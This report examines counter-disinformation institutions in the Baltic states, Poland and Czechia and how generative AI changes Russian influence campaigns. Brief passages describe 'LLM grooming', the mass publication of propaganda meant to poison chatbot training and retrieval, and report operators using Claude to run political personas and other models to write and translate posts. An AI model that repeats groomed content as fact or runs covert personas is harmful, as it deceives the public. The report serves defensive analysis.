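# Counter-disinformation institutions in the Baltic states, Poland and Czechia, and what generative AI does to their methods

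## Who are the institutions, and what were they built to counter?

Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Czechia have spent more than a decade building institutions to counter covert foreign campaigns to sway their publics. These include newsrooms that check claims, regulators that can take a television channel off the air, and bodies inside ministries and intelligence services. The campaigns are mostly Russian. *Frontiers of Influence* (Jasper, De Cuyper and Romansky, 2026), a ten-country comparison for the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies, also records Belarusian operations against Lithuania, especially during the 2021 migrant crisis, and a smaller Chinese presence in Estonia and Poland.

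Most of these institutions took shape when disinformation campaigns still required money and labour. A channel needed a studio, a comment under a news story needed a person to type it, and a propaganda site in Lithuanian needed someone who could write Lithuanian. Generative AI, meaning models that produce text, images, voices and video on request, has removed most of that expense and work. How much this hurts the institutions depends on what each of them does, which the field describes in its own vocabulary.

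### The vocabulary

An *influence operation* is a coordinated, concealed effort to shape opinion in a target country, whether or not its content is false. Týden's *Pavel označil dezinformace o Polsku za cílenou provokaci* (2026) reports that in August 2026 a fake profile of the Czech ambassador to Poland and a copy of Czech Radio's website made it seem that Poland was pressing to take over Czech territory. *Disinformation* is false or misleading content spread to deceive. The region's classic example is the 2007 claim that Estonia meant to destroy the Bronze Soldier, a Soviet war memorial in Tallinn.

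The EU prefers the term *foreign information manipulation and interference* (FIMI), which its diplomatic service coined in 2022. FIMI is defined by the actor's conduct, not by whether the content is false, and Jasper and colleagues note that most of it is lawful. When EU leaders nominated Kaja Kallas of Estonia as the EU's foreign policy chief in June 2024, a Russian campaign circulated a photograph of her as a teenager, sitting comfortably with her family. The picture was meant to suggest that Soviet repression cannot have been so bad, despite her account of her family's deportation to Siberia. A fact-checker can answer that insinuation, but there is no explicit statement to mark as false.

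*Coordinated inauthentic behaviour* (CIB) is when accounts work together while hiding who runs them. In June 2022, after Lithuania implemented an EU sanctions package against Russia, waves of inauthentic comments appeared on the social media pages of LRT, the Lithuanian public broadcaster. A platform could delete such accounts without taking a position on sanctions.

The most important distinction in judging the methods is between *content-based* measures, which depend on judging what a post says, and *behaviour-based* measures, which depend on how accounts, websites or payments behave. The Disinformation Analysis Centre at NASK, a Polish state research institute, uses both, according to NASK's *About the Disinformation Analysis Center*. One team works round the clock on individual items, archiving posts, judging their accuracy and intent, and reporting them to platforms. Two analysts assess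 each item independently. Another team looks for bot networks by mapping the connections between accounts and channels. The centre also uses the ABCDE scheme, which separates the actor, behaviour, content, degree of spread and effect.

Checking content and acting on behaviour both have drawbacks. Anyone with the language and some patience can check a public post, and readers get a correction they can use. But somebody has to repeat the work for every new claim, and a state that does it invites accusations of censorship. Behaviour-based action avoids most disputes over truth and can remove a thousand accounts at once. However, platforms hold the best evidence for it, such as login records and payment details, and genuine activists also coordinate. If a model can write a thousand versions of a lie, each judgement about content achieves less. Operators still need accounts, domains and advertising,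 which is a reason to expect behaviour-based measures to stay effective for longer, unless AI-run personas also learn to behave like ordinary users.

*Flagging* is reporting content or accounts to a platform and asking it to act. NASK's centre flagged 46,511 posts and accounts in 2025. It counts a report as *removed* if the platform deletes the item permanently, *moderated* if the platform labels the item, cuts part of it or suspends the account, and *rejected* if the platform refuses or doesn't answer within two weeks.

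*Attribution* is a reasoned public finding of who is behind a campaign. According to NÚKIB, the Czech cyber security agency, the Czech government made its first national attribution in 2025, when it blamed a state-sponsored actor for a cyber campaign against the foreign ministry. *Debunking* corrects a falsehood after it spreads, as the Lithuanian armed forces do with fake news about the military. *Prebunking* warns people about a falsehood or a technique before they encounter it. Lithuania's State Security Department did something close to this in 2021, when it warned that pro-Kremlin actors were trying to radicalise protests against lockdowns.

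A *deepfake* is AI-made or AI-altered video, audio or imagery that shows a real person doing or saying something they did not. A synthetic video of the Czech ambassador announcing a Polish claim would be a deepfake, while a forged profile in his name is only impersonation. *LLM grooming* is publishing propaganda in bulk so that language models, the systems behind chatbots, absorb it in training or retrieve it when they answer. Researchers usually cite the Pravda network as an example. It is a group of sites that republish Russian state material in many languages, including Polish, Czech and the Baltic languages.

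### How the bodies arose

In April 2007 the Estonian government moved the Bronze Soldier from the centre of Tallinn to a military cemetery. A false report that the statue had been destroyed fuelled riots, mostly by Russian-speaking residents, and large cyberattacks on Estonian institutions and businesses followed. Estonia now treats information as part of national defence. Its defence development plan has a chapter on strategic communication, the planned use of government messaging for security. Jasper and colleagues describe a fairly simple administrative system in which the Government Office coordinates the work, every ministry has at least one trained specialist, and these specialists meet weekly. The Estonian Defence League, a volunteer military force, has a cyber unit and started Propastop, whose volunteers watch the Russian information space for stories about Estonia.

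Russia's annexation of Crimea in 2014 made disinformation a regional concern. NATO's Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, a multinational body for research, training and advice, opened in Riga that year. In Lithuania, volunteers calling themselves elves began to organise against pro-Kremlin trolls.

Czechia followed after a National Security Audit listed foreign disinformation campaigns among the serious threats to internal security. The interior minister announced a new unit in May 2016, and it began work on 1 January 2017. The European Audiovisual Observatory put its planned staff at 15 to 20. The Czech Ministry of the Interior's *Centre Against Terrorism and Hybrid Threats* names the strategic communications teams of the Baltic states and the United Kingdom as the unit's models. Hybrid threats are hostile acts that mix means such as sabotage, hacking and propaganda. Much of the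 text lists what the unit would not do. It would not censor, interrogate or prosecute, and it would have no button for "switching off the internet". The ministry evidently expected a fight over free speech before the unit had published anything.

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 led governments to add funding, staff and coercive powers. Estonia's consumer and technical regulator, TTJA, ordered the suspension of Russian and Belarusian channels and news sites, and parliament then widened its power to block foreign services that incite hatred or justify war crimes. Lithuania's broadcasting regulator, LRTK, used emergency powers to do much the same, and in 2023 the country added a National Crisis Management Centre that operates around the clock. In Poland, where disinformation had only recently become a central policy concern, a ministerial order of 24 April 2024 created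 a unit in the foreign ministry. *Order no. 30 of the Polish Minister of Foreign Affairs* (Hansen-Staszyński, 2026) reproduces the text. The unit has the same name as the Disinformation Analysis Centre at NASK.

The Czech expansion was the least steady. In March 2022 the government hired a commissioner, Michal Klíma, to set up a strategic communication department and propose steps against disinformation. According to Rozanek, the government abolished his post and cancelled the action plan a year later, but the department continued.

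### What each kind of body may do

Fact-checkers have no more legal power than any other publisher. They can investigate, publish and flag content, and they can be sued for defamation. Several are part of commercial newsrooms. Konkret24 belongs to the Polish broadcaster TVN, and the news portals Delfi, in all three Baltic states, and 15min, in Lithuania, run their own checks. Others are non-profits, including Demagog in Poland, its namesake in Czechia, the Latvian investigative newsroom Re:Baltica and Lithuania's Debunk.org, which works with the elves and passes its findings to the authorities. Propastop falls between civil society and the state because a defence organisation created it. Alliance4Europe (2026) finds that such groups in Poland are often ahead in spotting new narratives and warning about them.

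Regulators can issue binding orders. Broadcasting councils license radio and television stations and can penalise them, and in Latvia and Lithuania they can also order internet providers to block websites. In Estonia, TTJA has that power. The grounds usually concern content, such as war propaganda, incitement or a threat to national security. A second kind of regulator, the *Digital Services Coordinator*, oversees the EU's platform law in one member state.

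State and security bodies mostly watch, assess and warn. Intelligence services may collect secret information, which fact-checkers cannot do, and publish some of it. Lithuania's State Security Department issues a yearly threat assessment, and the Czech counter-intelligence service, BIS, published its report for 2025 in late August 2026, according to Reflex's *Čínští špioni a ruský teror*. Strategic communication units advise ministers and prepare public messages. The Czech Government Office's *Odbor strategické komunikace státu*, a statement of the department's duties, lists monitoring threats, recommending responses to officials and preparing media campaigns. NASK's centre can flag content but cannot make platforms delete it.

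The bodies best placed to notice a campaign can seldom stop it. Buziashvili, Basaj and colleagues (2026) make this their central complaint in *Frontline operationalization*, a paper for the Casimir Pulaski Foundation in Warsaw. They argue that the ability to detect foreign information manipulation and interference (FIMI) has outpaced the ability to coordinate a response.

Jasper and colleagues describe the Estonian and Lithuanian institutions as they stood in December 2025, while several of the Polish and Czech entries below extend to the second half of 2026. This section excludes private news outlets.

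| Country | Body | Legal status and role |
|---|---|---|
| Estonia | Government Office | Central government; coordinates ministries |
| Estonia | TTJA | State regulator; can block channels and sites; Digital Services Coordinator |
| Estonia | Propastop | Volunteer-run non-profit that the Defence League started |
| Latvia | NEPLP (electronic media council) | Independent regulator; licenses broadcasters, can order sites blocked |
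| Latvia | PTAC (consumer protection centre) | State authority; Digital Services Coordinator |
| Latvia | Re:Baltica | Non-profit newsroom |
| Latvia | NATO StratCom Centre | Multinational organisation with NATO accreditation; no powers over media |
| Lithuania | State Security Department (VSD) | Intelligence service; lead body for assessing information threats |
| Lithuania | LRTK | Broadcasting regulator; can suspend channels and block sites |
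| Lithuania | RRT (communications regulator) | State regulator; Digital Services Coordinator |
| Lithuania | Debunk.org | Non-governmental organisation |
| Poland | NASK's Disinformation Analysis Centre | Unit of a state research institute; active in December 2026 |
| Poland | Foreign ministry's Disinformation Analysis Centre | Ministry unit under a 2024 order |
| Poland | UKE (communications regulator) | Its president is acting Digital Services Coordinator, without a permanent mandate |
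| Poland | Demagog | Association; active in 2026 |
| Czechia | Centre against Hybrid Threats | Interior ministry unit; analysis and communication only; active in 2026 |
| Czechia | BIS | Counter-intelligence service |
| Czechia | Strategic communication department | Government Office unit; abolished, according to an opposition MP in August 2026 |
| Czechia | ČTÚ (telecommunications office) | State regulator; designated Digital Services Coordinator |

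The Czech Ministry of the Interior's *Poskytnutí informací* (2026) lists the units the ministry closed on 1 January 2026. The Czech hybrid-threat centre, which has dropped terrorism from its name, is not among them. The claim about the strategic communication department comes from Jan Lipavský, a former foreign minister now in opposition. He said the closure was the reason the prime minister learned of the forged ambassador's profile from the press. The Ministry of Digital Affairs funds NASK's centre, though NASK states that the material on the centre's site does not represent the ministry's official position.

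### The Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), Regulation 2022/2065, sets duties for online platforms that grow with their size. An ordinary platform answers to the Digital Services Coordinator of the member state where it has its EU base, which for many of the big American companies is Ireland. A platform with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU is a *very large online platform* (VLOP). The European Commission is its main supervisor, alone enforces its extra duties, and can fine it up to 6 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover. The most important of these duties concern *systemic risks*, which are broad harms to, for example, elections, public debate or fundamental rights. At least once a year a VLOP must assess how its design, its recommendation system and the abuse of its service could cause such harms, take reasonable measures to reduce them, and submit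 to an independent audit. The act does not make lying illegal; other EU and national laws decide which content is illegal. A single false post about a Polish presidential candidate will therefore usually fall outside the law's reach, but a VLOP's risk assessment has to cover networks of fake accounts pushing thousands of such posts. A coordinator in Vilnius or Warsaw cannot order TikTok to change its recommendation system, but it can take complaints, pass evidence to the Commission or to Dublin, and certify organisations as *trusted flaggers*. Platforms must handle these organisations' notices about illegal content first.

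Poland and Czechia have been slow to establish even that modest role. Member states had until February 2024 to appoint their coordinators. Poland missed the deadline, and an undated Pulse-Z account describes the president of UKE as holding the job temporarily, without a lasting legal basis. Czechia named its coordinator but was slow to give it the necessary powers. In 2025 the Commission decided to take both countries to the EU's Court of Justice.

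### Why analysts call the region a testbed

Writers on the subject call the region a testing ground or laboratory without always distinguishing whether the attacker or the defenders are experimenting. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Russian Information War in the Baltic States* (2026) says Russia has used Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania as testing grounds for two decades. Buziashvili and colleagues apply the idea to the defenders, calling the three Baltic states, Finland and Poland, together with Ukraine, a laboratory for countering hybrid warfare. They do not include Czechia in this group.

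Besides its long exposure to disinformation, the region is instructive because its institutions differ enough to compare. Jasper and colleagues find permanent coordination between agencies in Estonia and Lithuania, while Poland has a medium, uneven system that tends to become active around elections and crises. Russian speakers make up roughly a quarter of Estonia's population and a large minority in Latvia, so Moscow can reach them without translation. The region also has frequent elections. Poland chose a president and Czechia a lower house in 2025, and Latvia's parliamentary election fell in October 2026.

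Estonian has only about a million speakers, and clumsy grammar used to expose foreign propaganda written in it. Fluent language models remove that protection. Small markets also support few newsrooms, and Buziashvili and colleagues warn that financially weak outlets leave gaps for hostile actors to fill. Poland is a useful contrast because Polish has close to 40 million speakers.

A testbed in the strict sense would also need controls, which these countries lack. Jasper and colleagues point out that existing comparisons explain resilience mainly by things that change slowly, such as weak populist movements or low use of social media, and do not measure what any particular countermeasure achieves. Estonia ranked sixth of 41 European countries for media literacy in 2026, and its high school students must take a 35-hour course on media and influence. If a false story stops spreading quickly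 in Estonia, the reason may be Propastop, TTJA, or readers who would not have believed it anyway.

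## What has generative AI changed in the campaigns against the region?

Before operators had cheap text generators, the Ghostwriter operation relied on hacking and the Doppelganger operation on copying.

FireEye, a US security company, coined the name Ghostwriter in 2020 for a run of hoaxes against Lithuania, Latvia and Poland. The operators broke into real websites, planted fabricated stories, and spread the links through spoofed emails and the blogs of invented commentators. In April 2020 they broke into the website of Poland's War Studies University and posted a letter forged in the name of its commandant, which called on Polish soldiers to resist an American occupation. Appearing on the university's own site made the letter more credible, but only until the university noticed it, and the next hoax needed another break-in.

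Ghostwriter also had its own outlet, The Baltic Word, a small operation that produced its articles by hand and had state media to distribute them. *Kremlin media legitimize Operation Ghostwriter outlet smearing NATO in the Baltic states* (2021), from the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), traces 13 Baltic Word articles that other outlets cited that year. The Kremlin-owned site Baltnews Lithuania picked up most of them. RIA Fan, which researchers connect to Yevgeny Prigozhin's St Petersburg troll farm, cited four.

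Doppelganger imitated news sites instead of breaking into them. According to *The Fake Websites Behind Seemingly Legitimate News*, an explainer from Vilnius University's political science institute (VU TSPMI), its operators bought dozens of domains resembling those of established news outlets and copied the outlets' designs. They did the same with accounts on Facebook and X, and bought advertisements from Meta. The US State Department and several groups of journalists traced the campaign to two Russian companies, the Social Design Agency and Structura.

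Doppelganger has continued since it was exposed, and some of its newer material is genuine. In November 2026 EUalive's *When genuine interviews feed a Russian disinformation network*, written with the Hungarian newsroom Átlátszó, reported that more than 500 Western public figures had appeared in real interviews on websites linked to the operation, often without knowing it.

### The EU's count of incidents

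The EU's diplomatic service publishes the nearest thing to a statistical series. Its fourth report on foreign information manipulation and interference (EEAS, 2026) recorded 540 incidents worldwide in 2025. The service attributed 29% to Russia and 6% to China. It left the other 65% unattributed, though it saw signs that these were coordinated with known Russian or Chinese assets.

An incident, in this count, is an action by one or more actors who pursue specific objectives and intend to deceive. Analysts break each incident down into "observables", which are individual pieces of content such as a text or a video, and the techniques the actors used. They record it in a standard data format so that they can compare incidents. Several related incidents can make up a campaign. The 540 incidents of 2025 involved about 43,000 observables and 10,500 channels, or roughly 80 observables per incident.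 If an AI model lets an operator publish ten times as many versions of one story, the number of observables rises, but the number of incidents may stay the same.

AI tools appeared in 147 incidents in 2025, or 27% of the total, up from 41 in 2024. These incidents vary widely, from a generated logo on a fake news site to a cloned voice in a forged broadcast. Part of the rise may be due to analysts looking harder in 2025. But the true share could well be higher than 27%, because competent machine-written text can't be reliably identified.

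There are few figures for this region. The EEAS counted 17 incidents against Poland, compared with 112 against Ukraine and 107 against France. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Czechia were not among the 15 most targeted countries, the last of which had 11. The EEAS does not monitor every language, and 88% of what it observed was on X, partly because X's data is easier to get than other platforms' data. A campaign in Latvian Facebook groups would have been much less likely to be counted than one on X.

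### Which parts of the work have become cheaper?

A campaign involves planning, writing, translation, producing voices and video, inventing personas, distribution and measuring the results. Generative AI has made writing, translation and production far cheaper, and personas too, though with a complication. It has changed planning and distribution much less, and there is hardly any public evidence about its effect on measurement.

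Operators now use generative AI to write articles for fabricated news sites and comments for bot accounts, and to rewrite genuine Western reporting into partisan versions. The EEAS found that the resulting texts followed near-identical templates in every language. They are easy to produce, but their repetitiveness gives analysts a pattern to recognise.

The best regional evidence on translation comes from OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024) describes how people working for Doppelganger used OpenAI's models to write comments in Polish, English, French, German and Italian for X and the image-sharing site 9GAG. Another Russian operation, which OpenAI called Bad Grammar, worked mainly on Telegram and targeted the Baltic states, Ukraine, Moldova and the United States. Its operators used the models to debug the code of a Telegram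 bot and to write short political comments. OpenAI found that neither operation had gained a meaningfully larger audience by using its models.

Doppelganger's Polish comments are better evidence than Bad Grammar's that operators use models to join a country's public debate in its own language. Bad Grammar's comments were in Russian and English, so they are no evidence that operators were using models to write in Estonian, Latvian or Lithuanian.

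Operation Undercut used AI-generated voices in some of its videos. In November 2024 Recorded Future, a US threat-intelligence company, attributed the operation to the Social Design Agency, one of the two companies behind Doppelganger. The short videos imitated Western news outlets and portrayed Ukraine's leaders as corrupt and Western military aid as useless. Some had narration in Polish, English, French and German without a foreign accent. Recorded Future tested some of these clips with a detection tool from the speech company ElevenLabs, which matched them to ElevenLabs' own product. Other videos had human narrators with audible Russian accents, so the synthetic voices were probably meant to avoid revealing the operation's Russian origin. Recorded Future judged the effect on European opinion to be minimal.

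The EEAS reported that by 2025 operators had moved from generic synthetic narration to cloning particular people's voices, both in Storm-1516 and in Operation Overload, a campaign that swamps fact-checkers with forgeries. Campaigns aimed at Poland have also used synthetic people, as in the TikTok videos known as Prawilne Polki, where AI-generated young women argued for leaving the EU. Much of the output is still poor. The EEAS found that ordinary viewers could easily tell that the AI videos of Storm-1516 and Overload were inauthentic, and that few real users engaged with them.

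A model can give an invented persona a face, a biography and a month of posts, but anyone who searches for the name will find nothing older than the campaign. A real journalist has a career that readers can look up, which is probably why Storm-1516 has begun to steal identities. *Disinformation update*, by gnidaproject, describes four episodes in which the group's operators published on fake media sites under the names of real journalists. One targeted Moldova, two targeted France and Armenia at the same time, and one targeted Germany through a supposedly Canadian website.

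AI helps least with distribution, as a campaign about drones showed in the spring of 2026. On 25 March stray Ukrainian drones, apparently bound for targets in Russia, crashed in Latvia and Estonia, and another incursion followed in Latvia on 7 May. Pro-Russian sources claimed that the Baltic states had opened their airspace to help Ukraine attack Russia. *Hot Report April 3* (2026), from the Baltic disinformation research centre BECID, drew on a Re:Baltica investigation to reconstruct the first stage of the campaign. Maps with speculative flight paths served as the supposed evidence. The television channel Rossiya 1 and the online show Solovyov Live repeated the claim, it spread to TikTok and news agencies, and then some actors in Estonia echoed it.

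Then the Russian state took over. Its foreign intelligence service, the SVR, issued a statement. VSquare, a Central European investigative outlet, reported that Russia's ambassador named five places in Latvia to the UN Security Council where he said Ukrainian drone units were stationed, and warned that NATO membership would not protect the country. When Latvian officials denied the story, some channels treated the denial as proof that the SVR had hit a nerve.

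The campaign got its reach from television, an intelligence service and Russia's seat on the UN Security Council, so a hand-drawn map would have worked as well as the AI-generated one. Even so, DFRLab's *Russian narratives about Baltic drone incursions miss Europe, land in Global South* (2026) found that the story failed to reach mainstream audiences in NATO countries and did best in Latin America and Africa.

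Planning also looks much as it did. Nearly half of the incidents the EEAS recorded followed a specific event, such as an election or breaking news, and someone still has to spot the opportunity. Models do help with the groundwork. Google's *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (2025) reported that state-linked operators used its Gemini model for research, drafting and translation, and that they became more productive without developing novel capabilities. Operators could always see view counts for free, but even with a language model they need a survey to find out whether anyone in Riga changed their mind.

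### Storm-1516 in the Baltic states

Storm-1516 is a Russian operation that Clemson University's Media Forensics Hub in the United States first spotted. It has technical ties to Project Lakhta, the late Yevgeny Prigozhin's disinformation enterprise, and public attributions link it to the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. The Ukrainian Week's *Storm-1516 and rise of Russia's disinformation networks* describes how such networks usually work. Companies make videos, articles and images, sometimes using actors, AI or genuine writers who do not know whose agenda they serve. Fake outlets or clones of real ones then publish the material.

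Between 30 July and 17 August 2026 the operation turned to Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania. In *Storm-1516 operation targets the Baltic states* (2026), DFRLab identified four falsehoods and judged that the operation aimed to undermine international trust in the three countries' ability to defend themselves and support Ukraine. By the end of August, NATO governments were openly discussing whether Russia meant to test the alliance.

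The stories came from X accounts that researchers had already connected to Storm-1516. One, ROYALMRBADNEWS, introduced two of the falsehoods, and another, camaradamachado, introduced a third. These three posts date from 30 July, 6 August and 14 August, according to the timestamps X encodes in post IDs. Two of the four campaigns used clones of reputable outlets.

The best-documented hoax, almost certainly one of the four, began to circulate on 14 August, the date of ROYALMRBADNEWS's second post. A video in the style of a Euronews report claimed that a Ukrainian soldier had shot dead three NATO servicemen in Latvia during the exercise Baltic Trust 26 and then killed himself. The exercise was real, and the operators used its real dates. By 6 September the video had reached more than 1.85 million people through dozens of accounts, according to *Falošní mŕtvi vojaci NATO či väzby na Epsteina*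 (2026), a summary by the Slovak television channel ta3 of research by the London company Refute.

Latvia's armed forces denied the story and called it a coordinated disinformation campaign (15min, *Latvija paneigė vaizdo įrašą*). The story kept spreading, in more languages, to influencers and pro-Russian channels. Euronews (2026) published an account of the forgery on 7 September, more than three weeks after the video appeared.

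Another hoax fits the pattern, though less exactly. The website euobserver.news, which imitated the Brussels outlet EUobserver, published an article tying Presidents Alar Karis of Estonia and Gitanas Nausėda of Lithuania to Jeffrey Epstein's trafficking network. Storm-1516 had used the theme before. EDMO (2026), a European network of fact-checkers and researchers, linked the operation to a false claim that implicated the Hungarian opposition politician Ágnes Forsthoffer in the Epstein case. The operators seem to reuse accusations against different people.

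It is unclear whether a model wrote the Epstein article or voiced the Euronews video, though either would be consistent with an operation that used cloned voices in 2025. DFRLab recognised copied websites, copied logos and known accounts, all of which Doppelganger already used in 2022. The hoaxes were plausible because they borrowed a brand and, in the Latvian case, referred to an event that was really taking place. An expert whom 15min's *Latvijoje* consulted about the shooting story also saw a familiar tactic.

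The figure of 1.85 million is about the size of Latvia's population, but a large part of the audience lived elsewhere, since the imitated outlets were international and the story also spread outside the Baltic states. It measures exposure, so it may include automated accounts and people who scrolled past. Still, it is much more than the "limited engagement" that the EEAS reported for Storm-1516's AI videos of 2025, and the hoax that reached it relied on an old technique.

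AI may matter more for the number of such imitations than for their quality. *Tyrimas*, a report in the Lithuanian newspaper Kauno diena on a September 2026 study, describes hundreds of fakes posing as European media, many of them in the run-up to the French elections. Ghostwriter's operators, who broke into newsrooms, could not have done so hundreds of times.

### A statistical comparison of 2016 and 2024

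Cho and Yoon (2026), in *Amplification to Synthesis*, tried to measure what generative AI has changed. They compared Twitter (now X) posts from about seven hours around a 2016 US presidential debate with posts from the same hours around a 2024 debate. The 2016 set contains 1,063 posts from accounts that Twitter had tied to the Russian troll farm. The 2024 set contains 132,923 election-related posts that researchers at the University of Southern California collected.

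Between 2016 and 2024, the share of original posts from the accounts rose from 59% to 93%, and the share of retweets fell from 40% to 0.01%. In 2016 the accounts repeated each other almost word for word, while in 2024 they put posts on the same subject in different words. Among posts that a language model had grouped by meaning, the average Jaccard score fell from 0.99 to 0.27. This score is the number of words that two texts share divided by the number of different words in both together, so 1 means the same vocabulary and 0 means no overlap.

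The third was timing. In 2016, 91% of posts went out in the same second as at least one other post, usually on an unrelated subject. In a random sample of 1,063 posts from 2024, the share was 8%. But within the most synchronised group on a single subject, the share rose from 13% in 2016 (2 of 15 posts) to 62.5% in 2024 (385 of 616). Cho and Yoon interpret this as a move from bulk amplification to targeted, freshly written messages, which a language model could produce. They stress that their study does not confirm that AI caused the change.

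The study probably doesn't show even a change in influence operations. It compares 2016 posts from known trolls with 2024 posts from anyone who was talking about the election, which nobody has attributed to an operation. The subjects of the 2024 posts include Taylor Swift's endorsement of Kamala Harris, and one example carries the hashtag of an Australian news channel. Thousands of people and newsrooms reacting to the same event produce the same pattern of one subject in many wordings.

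The other measures have similar problems. Retweets are so common on X that a share of 0.01% probably means the collectors left them out. The fall in synchrony is close to what chance would produce. If 1,063 posts fall at random over about 25,700 seconds, about 4% of them will share a second with another post, and a burst of activity during the debate would push that towards the observed 8%. Cho and Yoon acknowledge that different teams compiled the two datasets, that habits on the platform changed in the eight years between them, and that one evening is a small sample. The mismatch between trolls and the general public is a more serious problem than any of these.

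Some operators may be using language models to vary their wording, since they no longer have a reason to post the same sentence from fifteen accounts. Searches for identical text would miss them. But the most direct evidence, from the EEAS, is of AI-generated text that follows near-identical templates. In 2025 at least, many operators were not using their tools to vary what they posted.

### More of the same, or a new kind of campaign?

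Most of the regional evidence supports the modest view that AI gives operators more material in better language but otherwise leaves the campaigns unchanged. The August hoaxes used Doppelganger's methods, and the drone story spread through state television and diplomacy. The themes are also old. Disinfo Digest's *Rosyjska propaganda nasila ataki na suwerenność i integralność terytorialną państw bałtyckich* (2026), from the Polish foundation Info Ops Polska, found Russian propagandists in late October 2026 once again disputing the historical basis of Baltic statehood and presenting NATO's defences in the region as a provocation.

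The stronger view is that AI makes possible campaigns that no troll farm could have run. The clearest candidate is LLM grooming, which means publishing material intended for chatbots to pick up. The EEAS suspects the Pravda network of doing this. The closest precedent is search-engine spam, but that could only push a page up a list of results, while a chatbot may repeat the page's claims as its own answer.

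Generative AI may also have changed the campaigns by running personas as well as writing for them. *Operating Multi-Client Influence Networks Across Platforms* (2025), by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes a commercial operator who used Claude to manage more than 100 political personas on Facebook and X. The model wrote their comments and decided when each account should comment on, like or share the posts of real users. None of the content went viral, and Anthropic did not connect the operation to the Baltic states, Poland or Czechia. Prigozhin's employees made the same decisions themselves, so in one sense the model only makes the labour cheaper. But because it can manage each account separately, the accounts need not all post in the same second, and behaviour-based detection has often relied on that sort of regularity.

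AI's effect on these campaigns depends largely on whether operators use it to address people individually. Cho and Yoon cite experiments by Matz and colleagues in which political messages that ChatGPT tailored to the reader were more persuasive than generic ones. In 2025, the EEAS instead saw operators publish a steady stream of content without a clearly defined target and accept low engagement.

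Apart from grooming, the recorded cases in this region fit the modest view better. But the record is biased, because investigators find what is public and conspicuous. They report on a forged Euronews video on X within weeks, but may never report on a persona in a closed Facebook group who writes fluent Lithuanian and mentions the cost of supporting Ukraine once a fortnight.

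## Can fact-checkers keep up when fabrication is cheap?

Fact-checkers rarely see what circulates in closed groups either, and they have little time to check the claims that do reach them. In the International Fact-Checking Network's *State of the Fact-Checkers Report 2025* (2026), 62% of the 141 responding organisations had ten or fewer full-time employees, and 38% had cut staff during the year. A fabricated video now costs next to nothing to make, while a proper check can still take a person half a working day. Whether fact-checkers can keep up depends on how varied the fabrications are, because a thousand versions of one lie take far less work to check than a thousand different lies.

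### One check from start to finish

The forged Euronews report of August 2026, about a Ukrainian soldier who supposedly shot three NATO servicemen in Latvia, is a useful example to follow through the fact-checking process.

Fact-checkers find fabrications by watching social media, swapping warnings with colleagues abroad and taking tips from readers. Easier fabrication gives them more to look through, but software can transcribe videos, translate posts and group similar ones. In the network's survey, 77% of organisations used AI tools for research and 56% for translation. Full Fact (2026), a British charity, says its AI tools let small teams work "at internet scale".

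An editor then decides whether to check the claim. It has to be checkable, like "three soldiers died at this exercise", whereas "NATO wants war" mostly can't be checked. Editors also weigh the likely harm and how many people have seen the claim. Checking a claim that nobody has noticed may give it its first real audience, but view counts have become a poor guide to how many people have seen it, because operators can inflate them with bots.

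Tracing the source usually takes longest. The checker looks for the report on Euronews's own site, finds the earliest post and compares the details with other records. Here those records would confirm the exercise itself, because the forgers had used a real one. The decisive step is to ask the Latvian armed forces, and AI tools don't make their press officers answer faster. Generated pictures add to the work because there is no original for a reverse-image search to find, as there is when a hoaxer recycles a photograph from another war.

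The written verdict has to set out the evidence so that others can repeat the check. A language model can draft or translate the verdict, and 31% of the surveyed organisations used AI for writing or editing. A person is still responsible for the result, and lawsuits affected a fifth of the organisations in 2025.

On Facebook and Instagram, a partner organisation can then rate the post False, Partly False, Altered or Missing Context, the categories Meta lists in its reporting under the EU's disinformation code. The label appears on the post, and Meta's software looks for near-identical copies to label as well. X, where the Latvian hoax began, relies on Community Notes, which users write and rate.

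A finished verdict is most useful when a new version of the story appears. Fact-checkers tag their articles with ClaimReview, a machine-readable statement of the claim and the verdict, which Google used to display in search results. EFCSN's *The Great Retreat* (2026), a white paper from the European network that sets standards for fact-checkers, lists the end of this display among the platforms' withdrawals. Newsrooms can still reuse each other's work directly, but readers who search for the hoax are less likely to see the verdict in the results.

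### New lies and new versions of old ones

In an imaginary newsroom, with numbers chosen only for illustration, four fact-checkers each have six productive hours a day, 24 in total. A full check takes three hours, so the newsroom can finish eight a day. It takes five minutes to recognise that a post repeats a claim the newsroom has already checked and attach the old verdict.

| What arrives in one day | Work needed to answer all of it | What the newsroom manages |
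|---|---|---|
| 12 new claims | 36 hours | 8 of 12 |
| 120 new claims | 360 hours | 8 of 120 |
| 120 new claims, with AI tools that halve the time per check | 180 hours | 16 of 120 |
| 120 versions of one claim, all matched by hand | about 13 hours | all 120, and 3 other checks |
| 120 versions of one claim, software matching 9 in 10 | about 4 hours | all 120, and 6 other checks |

Faster tools barely help against new claims. To answer all 120, the newsroom would have to cut each check from three hours to twelve minutes, which is too short to wait for anyone to return a call. It can handle up to about 250 versions of a single claim a day by hand, but needs software beyond that.

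Many campaigns do fit the lower rows of the table. Jacobson (2026), in *At GlobalFact 2026, fact-checkers report challenges, resilience*, reports that Baltic journalists keep encountering claims that NATO provoked the war in Ukraine, that Volodymyr Zelensky and his circle are getting rich from it, and that refugees receive benefits at the expense of longtime residents. Much of the material making these claims is old.

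One theme can include many separate claims, though. Stories about an invented villa and an invented yacht both accuse Zelensky of corruption, but evidence against one doesn't refute the other. An operator with a language model can change the details every time, and each change moves some of the newsroom's work from the rows of the table that take little effort to those that take a lot.

Rewording is a lesser problem. For *Generative Propaganda*, Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues (2025) interviewed 72 people in Taiwan and India, including fact-checkers, journalists and political consultants. The interviewees had seen fewer deceptive deepfakes than they expected, but described other uses of generative AI. One was "AIPasta", in which a model rewrites one message many times to make it seem to come from many people. Software that compares meaning as well as wording can catch such posts if it handles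 the language well, but 37% of the organisations in the network's survey complained of poor support for languages other than English.

### Operation Overload

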